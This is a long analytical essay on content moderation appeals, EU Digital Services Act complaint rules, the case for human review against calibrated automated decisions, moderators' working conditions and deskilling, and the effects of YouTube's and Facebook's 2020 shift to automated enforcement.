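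In its reply to the ruling, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta described a similar feature, called an "appeals circuit breaker", and said more teams were likely to adopt it. For some established banks, staff already removed items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish its banks' error rates broken down by policy, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture because a later step may correct an earlier step's error. In the cartoon case, the later steps corrected 210 removals but did not fix what had caused them.

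### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users clear and specific reasons when they remove a post or restrict an account. Platforms must also run an internal complaint system, reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint shows it was wrong, and send the user a reasoned answer. Under Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not rely on automation alone to make them.

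Article 20(6) covers only complaints, so it does not stop a platform from removing a post without human involvement, provided that people take part if the user objects. It also doesn't specify what the staff must do. Having a reviewer read the post, the complaint and the rule before deciding would clearly satisfy it. It is less clear whether a platform could let a model answer every complaint while a qualified person supervises the system and checks a sample. The ban on purely automated decisions suggests that a person must contribute to each one, but this arrangement could also count as supervision.

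The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has recently focused on how users complain. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that users who appeal will get a text box to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files. The Commission had criticised Meta for not letting users attach documents, for example to prove that a Facebook page was theirs.

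The text box could matter a good deal because, without new information, the second decision rests on the same evidence as the first. But Ströbele Romero doubts that the box will be enough to undo wrongful account bans, since Meta apparently handles complaints automatically too. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will examine the attached evidence and what part automation will play. The promises don't cover this, and the Commission has no other open case about Meta's complaint handling.

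The rules may be revised. On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence to help it evaluate the Act, and The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists complaint handling and outside dispute settlement among the subjects.

### Bodies outside the platform

A user who loses an internal complaint, or wants to skip that step, can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies. All are free for users, the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins, and the decisions are not binding.

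Sullivan and two colleagues work with an industry group of platforms on this system, and they object to the fees. The system drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside dispute process made a platform's decisions more accurate. In the experiment, rulings were binding and complainants paid a fee, which they got back if they won. EU lawmakers made the rulings non-binding and the user fee optional. Because users choose their dispute body, competition pushed the fee to zero. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They may be right that a small fee would discourage weak complaints, but it would also discourage some good ones, especially from people with little money.

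Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, has published the most detailed figures. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026 and gives results for cases in which staff could review the content.

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
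| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

Nearly half of the reviewed cases were reports of hate speech that a platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of these cases and 48% of the others. The overall disagreement rate of 59% therefore depends heavily on which cases people chose to submit.

The Centre also made 7,378 default decisions, in which it ruled for the user without seeing the content because the platform had not sent it. Most disputes about suspended accounts ended this way. Including default decisions would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but they show only that the platform failed to cooperate. The platform can ignore these rulings.

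The latest figures are higher. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, with 74% of platforms' decisions overturned where staff could review the content. From April to September, scams were the largest category among eligible disputes, and the Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases of reported scam content left online, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). A larger share of such cases would raise the average even if platforms' decisions had not got worse.

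The Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that year and received two. YouTube, which Google owns, had earlier told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. The Centre also does not know how often platforms follow its rulings. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, lists exchanging case information and carrying out decisions among five problem areas.

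### What a reversal rate measures

Internal complaints are far more common. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed about 50 million (30%) of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally since the Act began to apply. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' own reports that they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints (39.1%) in the second half of 2025. This figure counts partial reversals and includes only platforms that disclosed outcomes, so the difference does not establish that the reversal rate rose. If complaints continued at the pace of that half-year, there would be about 2,000 for every dispute that reached the Appeals Centre.

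People choose whether to appeal, and those with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. Each invented platform in this table removes 10,000 posts, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 100 (10% of them) | 100 (20% of them) |
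| Appeals against correct removals | 180 (2% of them) | 95 (1% of them) |
| Reversal rate | 100 of 280 = 36% | 100 of 195 = 51% |

Platform B makes half as many mistakes but has the higher reversal rate. A company can't estimate its errors from appeals unless it knows how many people with a good case didn't appeal, and finding that out again takes random audits.

The circuit breaker also fails when too few users appeal. If the software removes 10,000 copies of an image and 1% of the affected users appeal, the company gets 100 appeals. If the image circulates in a small community and the software removes 100 copies, the same rate produces one appeal, and a circuit breaker that requires five never takes effect.

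### Mistakes with nobody to appeal them

Someone whose post is removed knows about the removal and has a reason to object. When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, its author has no reason to object, and the mistake surfaces only if someone else sees the post, recognises the violation and reports it. Reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in the EU took 11 to 20 clicks, which Meta has promised to cut to two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The post with the monkey emoji reached the Board only because one of the people who reported it kept appealing.

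Organised groups can fill part of this gap. The Appeals Centre credits strong engagement from user groups for its busiest month, March 2026. As a result, there is plenty of evidence about hate speech against groups with active organisations and much less about everything else. A fraud victim may not know that a post was a scam until the money has gone, and members of a private group who enjoy a post that breaks the rules have no reason to report it.

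AI training has no equivalent to a platform's appeals process. Suppose an automated rater marks down a harmless answer about medicine doses, which a model wrote during training and no user ever saw. The model becomes slightly more likely to refuse such questions, and months later it refuses one from a nurse. The nurse can click a thumbs-down button to complain about the refusal, but neither the nurse nor the developer can easily trace it to one rating among many thousands. A rating that wrongly approves a harmful answer is even harder to notice, since the user who later receives such an answer may have wanted it. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore learn little about its raters' errors in either direction, so experts have to check randomly chosen ratings to find the kinds of errors that appeals reveal on a platform.

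### The first review of a banned account

In June 2026 the Oversight Board published *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, its first review of a permanently disabled account. Users cannot appeal account bans to the Board, so Meta referred the case. It concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

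Meta reviewed these threats only because the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff missed the threats but removed a post that called her a "whore". After a second complaint, they found the threats and banned the account. The Board agreed with the ban but pointed out that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

It also found faults in how Meta bans people generally. Two of the company's pages give different numbers of strikes, five and ten, after which it may restrict a user from posting for 30 days. Reviewers deciding whether a threat justifies an immediate ban had only broad factors to go on, such as "user behavior and recent activity". Instagram has no penalty between a ban on live broadcasting and the loss of the account. Meta had banned this user from live broadcasting ten times, although the offending material was in ordinary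 posts.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. They came largely from people who said that they did not understand why Meta had banned them or that the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Some reported that the company had rejected their appeals within moments. These comments are also a biased sample, and the Board calls the experiences anecdotal. They can't show how often Meta bans the wrong person, but they show what people can lose when it does, including business contacts and a circle of friends.

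The Board's main principle for appeals is that a company should not simply rerun the automated process that made the original decision, since the inputs have not changed. A second run might change a borderline decision, but it won't correct an error that the model makes every time. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and wants companies to prioritise human review in edge cases, above all for bans that follow a single violation. It did not ask for human review of every appeal, and it accepted that AI could make reviews more accurate. Because the case was a pilot, these are guiding principles, not formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the ruling. It had already said in March that people would keep a key role in high-risk decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts.

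### The argument for a human decision

The idea that people are entitled to a human decision is older than language models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Council of Europe in 2018 and the UN's special rapporteur on free expression in 2022 called on social media companies to allow human review of moderation decisions.

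One argument for such a right is based on dignity. When a classifier bans someone for child exploitation, it has found that their account resembles other accounts, but the person experiences the ban as an accusation of a terrible crime. It seems wrong for a company to make that accusation without anyone considering whether it is true. This argument is strongest for serious accusations and heavy penalties, and weaker for decisions like spam filtering, which few people would find insulting.

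Another argument for human review is that users should be able to learn why the company decided as it did, reply, and perhaps change the reviewer's mind. Language models have weakened this argument, because they can read a complaint, answer it point by point and reverse the decision. It is doubtful that a model's answer gives the actual grounds for the decision, but the same doubt applies to people's answers. In the cartoon case, Meta replaced one wrong reason with another on appeal and kept the result.

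Accountability is harder to hand over to a model. Someone who signs a decision can be asked to defend it and can face consequences for carelessness. They can also object that a rule makes no sense in a particular case and raise the problem with whoever wrote it. In practice, a contractor with a long queue and no power to question the rule can do neither. The company has to answer for the decision whether a contractor or a model made it, so accountability is a better argument for a named, senior decision-maker than for human review as such.

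### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq writes mainly about the state's use of predictive software in decisions about bail and welfare. He considers several possible grounds for the right, including accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the quality of official reasoning. He finds that none of them justifies the right in general. Human officials are often inaccurate, biased and unable to explain their decisions. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

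In the narrow sense, a model is calibrated if 95% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence are correct. The right Huq proposes is broader and is meant to address concerns about discrimination, privacy and due process. Under it, a platform could not use average accuracy to defend a model that was accurate in English but not in Romanian.

The proposal has an obvious appeal for content rating. If 5% of a model's bans are wrong and 10% of human reviewers' bans would be, requiring human reviewers would double the number of innocent users who lose their accounts, assuming the same number of bans.

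Calibration is a property of many decisions together, so even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong about a particular person. If such a model bans 10,000 accounts, each with 95% confidence, 500 of those bans are wrong. The people affected need a way to present evidence the model did not have, such as proof that a stranger had taken over the account.

Huq asks whether a person or a machine should decide, whereas Article 20(6) leaves the first decision to the machine and brings in a person on appeal. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still help if the two make different mistakes. If all 500 wrongly banned users appealed and a reviewer recognised 80% of the errors, 100 would stay banned. The reviewer would also restore some accounts that deserved their bans.

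### A reviewer who approves in seconds

Both rights give users less protection when the human reviewer sees the model's verdict, glances at the post and clicks "uphold". Companies have a strong incentive to allow such quick reviews. The 45.3 million complaints that Maynard counted would occupy about 4,200 full-time reviewers for half a year at five minutes each, but only 140 at ten seconds each. The longer reviews would cost 30 times as much, although some of the world's richest companies would share that cost and could afford it.

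When a reviewer approves a model's decision without considering the accusation, the process formally satisfies the right to a human decision but serves none of the reasons for having it. The explanation comes from the model, and the reviewer could not defend the decision if asked. In one respect the user is worse off than with an openly automated answer, because the company can now say that a person looked at the case.

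Such a reviewer also makes the company's moderation look more accurate in a transparency report. Platform A in the table received 280 appeals, of which 100 were justified. If its reviewers upheld nine in ten of the wrong removals without reading them, they would restore only 10 posts, and the reversal rate would drop from 36% to under 4%.

Huq's right to a good machine decision does better on this test because it never depended on the reviewer. If the model is well calibrated, a reviewer's meaningless click doesn't make it less accurate. But someone has to check the calibration, and a company might do so by counting every decision upheld on appeal as correct. It would then count the model as correct for the 90 users whose justified appeals the reviewers rejected. Enforcing the right therefore also requires people to judge some cases carefully without first seeing the machine's answer.

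A company can test fairly easily whether appeal reviewers do this by slipping 50 decisions that experts agree are wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reverse. The reviewers are doing their job if they reverse 45, but are approving whatever they see if they reverse only 5. Regulators could ask for this number when they enforce Article 20(6), which currently requires only that the staff be qualified.

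A right to a human decision is worth having only if the reviewer has enough time, access to the user's evidence and the power to overturn the model. The right makes most sense for permanent bans and accusations of serious crimes. Someone whose joke was deleted is probably better served by a model that corrects the mistake within a minute than by a person who gets to it in 65 days, the Appeals Centre's average in the year to March 2026.

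Even a good individual right does little for the second purpose of an appeal. In the cartoon case, 210 users won their appeals, but the image stayed in the bank. A right concerning the accuracy of the whole system comes closer to addressing the problem, since an auditor who tested the bank's entries might have found the cartoon. But the appeals had already pointed to it, and Meta had no one with a duty to act on them.

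## What human raters learn from the work

Reference sets, random audits and appeals all need people who can tell when a model's label is wrong. Some of those people learned to do this by rating posts all day, a job that companies are now automating. How much is lost depends on what raters learn from the work, whether the people who write the rules hear about it, and how long the knowledge lasts after they stop rating.

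### Inside one moderation team

*Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014), one of the first academic studies of paid moderators, is based on seven long interviews. Three of the people interviewed had moderated for a company Roberts calls MegaTech, a large American site for users' videos. They reviewed videos that users had flagged. The software split each video into up to 40 small stills, and the moderators recorded their decisions with keyboard shortcuts. Max Breen, one of the three, said that by the end a video took one to three seconds. Josh Santos compared the job to factory work.

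Even at that speed, they noticed patterns that a single video would not reveal. Breen described "dare videos", in which bored young teenagers asked strangers for challenges, and some adults replied with requests whose sexual meaning the children did not recognise. Someone who saw only one of these videos might find no reason to remove it. The team learned of the pattern from a user who kept flagging examples, and took down thousands of them.

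Santos noticed that the team applied the same rule differently to different countries. The team left up violent footage from the war in Syria, often with an age restriction, because activists had few other places to publish it. It removed very similar footage from Mexico's drug war, and the policy team told Santos that the Mexican videos were not newsworthy enough. Santos thought the difference came from one policy employee's strong interest in the Middle East. A moderator who handles both sets of videos in one shift is well placed to notice this kind of inconsistency.

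But seeing a lot of material doesn't always bring understanding. Caitlyn Brooks, the third moderator, decided whether war footage stayed up and said she still didn't really understand what was happening in the wars.

Local knowledge depends even more on who does the rating. *Commercial Content Moderation* (Roberts, 2016) points out that moderators in other countries have to learn the racist and homophobic imagery of a culture that isn't theirs. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) describes African moderators whose guidelines were designed for English-speaking countries and give them little help with the politics and languages of their own societies. An industry practitioner quoted in *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said that one company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they did not understand, and a former employee of a social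 media company recalled that it had two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

The right comparison for a model that rates posts in a dialect is a moderator who lives where people speak it and hears a new insult before many people have written it down. Companies have often not hired such moderators, or have hired them and given them other content to rate. A model that reads the dialect passably would still be better than a rater who doesn't read it.

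### From the queue to the rulebook

MegaTech's moderators had fairly direct access to the small team that wrote its rules. The two groups met every week, and between meetings a moderator could send the policy team a video and ask why the rules allowed it. Breen used the meetings to argue against a rule under which blackface did not count as hate speech by default. He said the policy team always listened but never changed the rule. Santos thought contractors had no real influence, and that policy changed only when a rule became a legal problem or an embarrassment. His contract lasted a year, and when it ended the company lost whatever he had learned.

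The policy team may have had reasons that the moderators never heard. Breen's complaint was about what the rule should be, and a policy team can understand such a complaint and still reject it. Santos's complaint deserved a fuller answer, because it suggested that the company was applying different standards to similar videos.

Outsourcing puts more people between raters and those who write the rules. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed two groups who produced data for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Seven internal annotators could ask the researchers questions and get immediate, personal replies. For 40 external annotators, the researchers sent replies in a batch to an intermediary, who decided what to pass on. A content moderator at a subcontractor is in much the same position as the external group, though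 the study did not cover moderation.

Moderators' decisions become training data for automated systems, so some of what moderators know is passed on without anyone asking for it. A classifier trained on the removed dare videos may learn to flag similar ones. But the labels don't include the moderators' reasons, so policy writers don't learn from them that the rule needs a clause about disguised requests.

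*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proposes that annotators help write the guidelines and keep a log of their discretionary calls, with reasons, for later audits. Language models now make such a log more useful, because they can sort thousands of short notes by guideline clause and show the policy team which clause causes the most trouble. But moderators who spend two seconds on a video won't write these notes.

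### Low pay, quotas and trauma

The job also harms many of the people who do it. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers. It covers Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and reports post-traumatic stress, substance dependency, union-busting and confidentiality agreements that keep workers quiet. A summary of the report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, says that the research took place from August to October 2024 and that 42 of the 113 worked for Meta subcontractors. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, one of the Equidem researchers describes long hours without breaks, repeated exposure to extremely violent videos, and mental breakdowns.

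Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 current and former data workers, nearly all of them content moderators. Sixty-three answered a question about problems at work.

| Problem | Workers reporting it, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Low pay | 56 |
| High emotional stress | 54 |
| Fear of reprisal for speaking up | 52 |
| Lack of psychological support | 47 |
| Strict confidentiality agreements | 42 |
| Unclear job expectations | 40 |

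Of the 56 people who reported their pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with average monthly earnings of $590 in Kenya. The paper's figure of 42 leaves out the five who earned under $100. One moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes.

Neither study can show how common these problems are across the industry. The African Content Moderators Union distributed the questionnaire through its network, and its officers are among the paper's authors. Most respondents had lost or left their jobs, and almost all who gave a location were in Kenya. Still, the fear of reprisal affects what companies learn from raters, because a moderator afraid to complain about a quota is unlikely to report that a rule makes no sense.

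Working conditions also limit what raters can learn. Most frontline reviewers on large platforms have no discretion, and according to Chakrabarti and colleagues, their guidelines often tell them when to pass a post to someone else. These reviewers mainly get practice at following instructions, so automating much of their work destroys less expertise than critics of automation suggest. The moderators at MegaTech may have learned more than most because they could argue with the policy team every week.

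Automation can also spare reviewers from seeing disturbing posts, depending on which posts the company automates. Suppose a reviewer sees 500 posts a day, 25 of them disturbing. If a model handles the plainly harmless posts and people review only those it flags as suspicious, the reviewer's next 500 might include 150 disturbing ones. If the model instead handles the most obviously disturbing posts, the reviewer would see fewer than 25.

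*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that seeing moderators mainly as victims led companies to automate their work, often at the expense of what they contributed, instead of improving conditions or making better use of their expertise. The union members who worked with Pidoux and colleagues similarly do not reject the work itself, but want recognition for the skill it takes. A company could act on both concerns by keeping fewer raters, paying them properly and giving them harder cases with time to think, if it chose to spend some of the savings from automation on them.

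### Automation moves the work

Several researchers argue that automation changes where people work but does not end the need for them. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) studied people in France who do small paid tasks online. They inventoried the platforms that offer such tasks, interviewed three clients and platform owners, and analysed 908 questionnaires from workers on the platform Foule Factory. They found people preparing data for AI, checking its output, and sometimes doing work that was supposed to be automatic. They concluded that this labour is a permanent part of making AI. They also cite Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who use the phrase "paradox of automation's last mile" for the way technical progress keeps creating leftover tasks for people.

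Shagun Jhaver and colleagues found something similar on Reddit, where volunteers run the communities. In 2019 they published interviews with 16 moderators who used Automoderator, a tool that removes posts matching patterns the moderators write. The tool saved them a lot of tedious work. But people still had to monitor the system, review appeals, explain decisions and adjust the policies, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues' summary of the finding.

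These studies predate the language models that now do the rating, and data preparation needs have since changed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* reports that models trained by trial and error on a few hundred labelled examples often matched or beat those trained in the older way on tens of thousands. Antonio Casilli, one of the three French researchers, still maintains in WageIndicator's *The myth of automation* that AI depends on cheap human labour. He may be right that some will always remain. But even if new human tasks keep appearing, we can't tell from that how many there will be or who will get them. If a company replaced 1,000 raters with 20 people who check a model, the human work would have shifted to checking, but there would be 980 fewer jobs.

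The amount of work left to people can still be large. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. The rest could be as many as 5.6 million videos. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people catch what the software misses, including terrorist material and child sexual exploitation.

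### Where the next experts would come from

The expert reviewers who label reference sets need training, and the Meta paper on reinforcement learning gives a rare account of it. Policy writers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then train the reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and these often need several rounds of correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold.

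Two months of training is short enough that a company short of experts could apparently train more within a quarter, provided it still had policy writers to teach them. But the paper does not report what the reviewers had done before. The same training may produce a different reviewer if the person starts with three years in a moderation queue rather than a general degree.

There is some evidence that people do move up from reviewing content to more senior jobs. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, held six workshops in 2022 with 33 professionals who worked on or studied moderation. One had started as an outsourced safety specialist for Airbnb and become a programme manager at Discord, a chat platform. Another had gone from market specialist at Facebook to policy manager. Nine of the 33 had been moderators, some as volunteers, and the other 24 had entered the field in other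 ways. Blackwell recruited mostly through personal contacts and acknowledges that the more precarious workers are missing. Those workers could say how often people fail to advance.

Cutting frontline reviewers could lead to a shortage of experts. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 experts and loses a quarter of them each year. It promotes one in 40 of its frontline reviewers annually, so 1,000 reviewers supply the 25 new experts it needs. If it cuts the frontline to 200, the same promotion rate supplies only five a year.

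| Time after the cut | Experts |
|---|---|
| At the cut | 100 |
| 1 year | 80 |
| 2 years | 65 |
| 3 years | 54 |
| Eventually | 20 |

Little seems wrong in the first year. Twenty experts may be plenty for training a model if that takes a few hundred labels instead of tens of thousands, but checking the model can take far more. The earlier prevalence example needed 38,000 human labels to estimate one false positive rate precisely. At 300 labels a week each, 20 experts would need more than six weeks to produce them, for one policy and without any corrections.

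Instead of relying on promotion, the company could also hire linguists, lawyers or experienced volunteer moderators and train them directly. A frontline reviewer might see 500 posts in a day and learn something from five of them, whereas a trainee could spend the day on 50 hard cases with an expert explaining each one. Entry-level rating was probably never the best way to train experts, but companies were paying for it anyway, and a training programme needs its own budget.

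### What happens to a skill that people stop using

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* predicts that people who stop applying rules lose expertise, but it offers no data to support this. The idea has a long history in other fields.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to industrial plant operators when a machine takes over routine control. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and operators who only watch get little practice. When the machine fails, they have to handle an unusual situation with less recent experience than if they had been running the plant themselves. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned from running it by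 hand, but later operators don't have that experience. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Unlike plant operators, content reviewers don't have to take over within seconds to prevent an explosion, so they have time to reread the guideline or ask a colleague. Bainbridge's point about later generations of operators applies much more closely to content rating. Today's appeal reviewers may have rated thousands of posts without a model's suggestion, and their successors may never have done so. Reviewers also have to keep up with slang, and even one who forgot nothing would fall behind after a year away. Plant operators mostly don't have this problem, because the physics of a boiler stays the same.

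The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

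The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop. Three months seems too short for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. It is more plausible that the doctors' attention changed, since someone used to AI highlighting may search less actively when nothing is highlighted.

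If so, the result is most relevant to reviewers who watch long videos in which a model marks the suspicious moments. It is less relevant to someone applying a written rule to a two-line post, because there is nothing to search for. It has little bearing on the knowledge of slang, evasions and bad rules that moderators pick up, which a test of visual detection doesn't measure.

Without waiting for better studies, a platform could test its own reviewers by having them rate expert-labelled posts before a new tool arrives, then a fresh set three months later with the tool switched off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, it would need about 900 violating posts in each round, or 45 for each of 20 reviewers.

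### Rare violations are easier to miss

A reviewer can also get worse because there is less to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a task like screening luggage by X-ray. The tools were equally hard to see throughout, and only their frequency changed.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
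|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and become less willing to say they have found something. Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test mammograms into radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

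Part of the effect may come from people pressing a key too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer in a simpler search task, and the extra misses largely disappeared, though other researchers found that the misses persisted with harder images. An undo button would be a simple precaution for reviewers who use keyboard shortcuts.

For content rating, the effect matters most in random audits, because a random sample of posts that a model has passed contains very few violations, while a queue of escalated posts may contain many. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 passed posts, ten of which contain violations. If the auditor misses 30% of the violations, as the volunteers did, the audit finds seven and the company reports an error rate of 0.7% instead of 1%.

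The company could correct for missed violations if it knew what share its auditor misses. Companies usually measure this on a reference set, but the result would be misleading because reference sets contain far more violations than real traffic does. By the earlier estimate, about 58% of Pinterest's set for adult content was violating. On a set like that, the auditor might miss only 7% of violations, and the corrected error rate would be 0.75%, which would leave most of the gap.

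Text is probably less affected than images. A reviewer reads a short post to the end, so they can't miss a violation by stopping early. But they can still become reluctant to call something a violation after hundreds of harmless posts, and an implied insult like the monkey emoji is easy to excuse. Reviewing a long video or comment thread is much more like the luggage task.

### Practice sets, planted items and rotation

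Weapons are rare in airport baggage, so software inserts images of fictional ones into the X-rays of real bags. A company can do the same with posts. If it adds 100 known violations to the 1,000 posts in the audit example, the share of violations rises from 1% to 10%. At the volunteers' miss rates, the auditor would then miss 16% of the real violations instead of 30%. The company can also use the planted posts to measure the auditor's miss rate during real work, and correct its results with that rate instead of one from an artificial test. If the auditor misses 16 of the 100, the true miss rate is probably between 9% and 23%.

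Planting posts adds about 10% to reviewers' work. It also exposes them to disturbing material they didn't need to see, which is hard to justify for the worst categories. Because planted posts are of kinds that someone has already recognised, they keep reviewers alert but don't show whether reviewers would notice a new coded insult.

Practice sets avoid some of the extra exposure because short sessions can be enough. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets after brief bursts of practice in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. A company could start each shift with 20 recent cases on which a model and an expert disagreed, and show the expert's reasons after each answer. It would need to replace the cases often so that reviewers practise recognising the evasions people currently use.

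Rotation keeps reviewers doing the whole task. For a few hours a week, they would rate ordinary posts without seeing the model's label, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift. Their labels would also be useful for random audits, which need independent ratings. Rotation can also move people away from distressing categories before the work harms them, though it spreads the exposure over more people.

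The policy writers could also take turns rating content. Someone who spent an afternoon a week in MegaTech's queue would have seen the Syrian and Mexican videos within minutes of each other, without a contractor having to point them out, and would have learned what it is like to decide in two seconds.

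## What happened when companies cut their raters

In the spring of 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent content reviewers home. Reviewers normally work in offices to protect users' data, so much of their work could not be done at home, and both companies relied more on automated systems. The companies kept publishing quarterly figures, which make it possible to compare the months before and after the change.

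### More removals at YouTube, fewer at Facebook

YouTube could either limit automated enforcement to what its remaining reviewers were able to check, or let software remove more videos unchecked and accept more mistakes. It chose the second, and removed more videos than in any earlier quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The total rose from six million to over 11 million, MyJoyOnline reports. Removals tripled in two sensitive areas, violent extremism and child safety.

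| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6 million | Over 11 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

The appeal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), and the reinstatement figures come from the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020). The latter puts first-quarter appeals at 116,000, which is probably a misprint, since Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) also reports that appeals doubled.

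Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but they won about twice as often in the second. The software may have made more mistakes than the reviewers had, but YouTube had also put more resources into appeals because it expected more of them, which may have led it to reverse more decisions. The figures also cover only the few people who appealed. Of the removed videos, 42% had no views, so nobody except the uploader was likely to notice that they were gone. YouTube later brought human moderators back, and its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that computers lacked people's grasp of cultural context (summarized in YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators*).

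Some kinds of removal fell at Facebook. The company acted on 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). On Instagram, removals in this category rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, and removals for child nudity and sexual exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

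Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) attributes the fall to the shortage of reviewers. In these categories, the company relied heavily on people to review posts and to improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. The shortage therefore reduced the number of human decisions and also left the software with less to match against.

Losing raters can apparently raise or lower the number of removals, depending on what the system does with suspicious posts that nobody is available to review. YouTube removed such videos. More posts probably stayed up on Facebook in the categories where it depended on people to confirm violations.

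Facebook also cut back appeals so far that almost nobody could make one that quarter, so a drop in appeals did not mean its decisions had improved. The company also could not calculate the prevalence of violent and graphic content because it had concentrated on removing harmful posts, according to The Next Web (2020).

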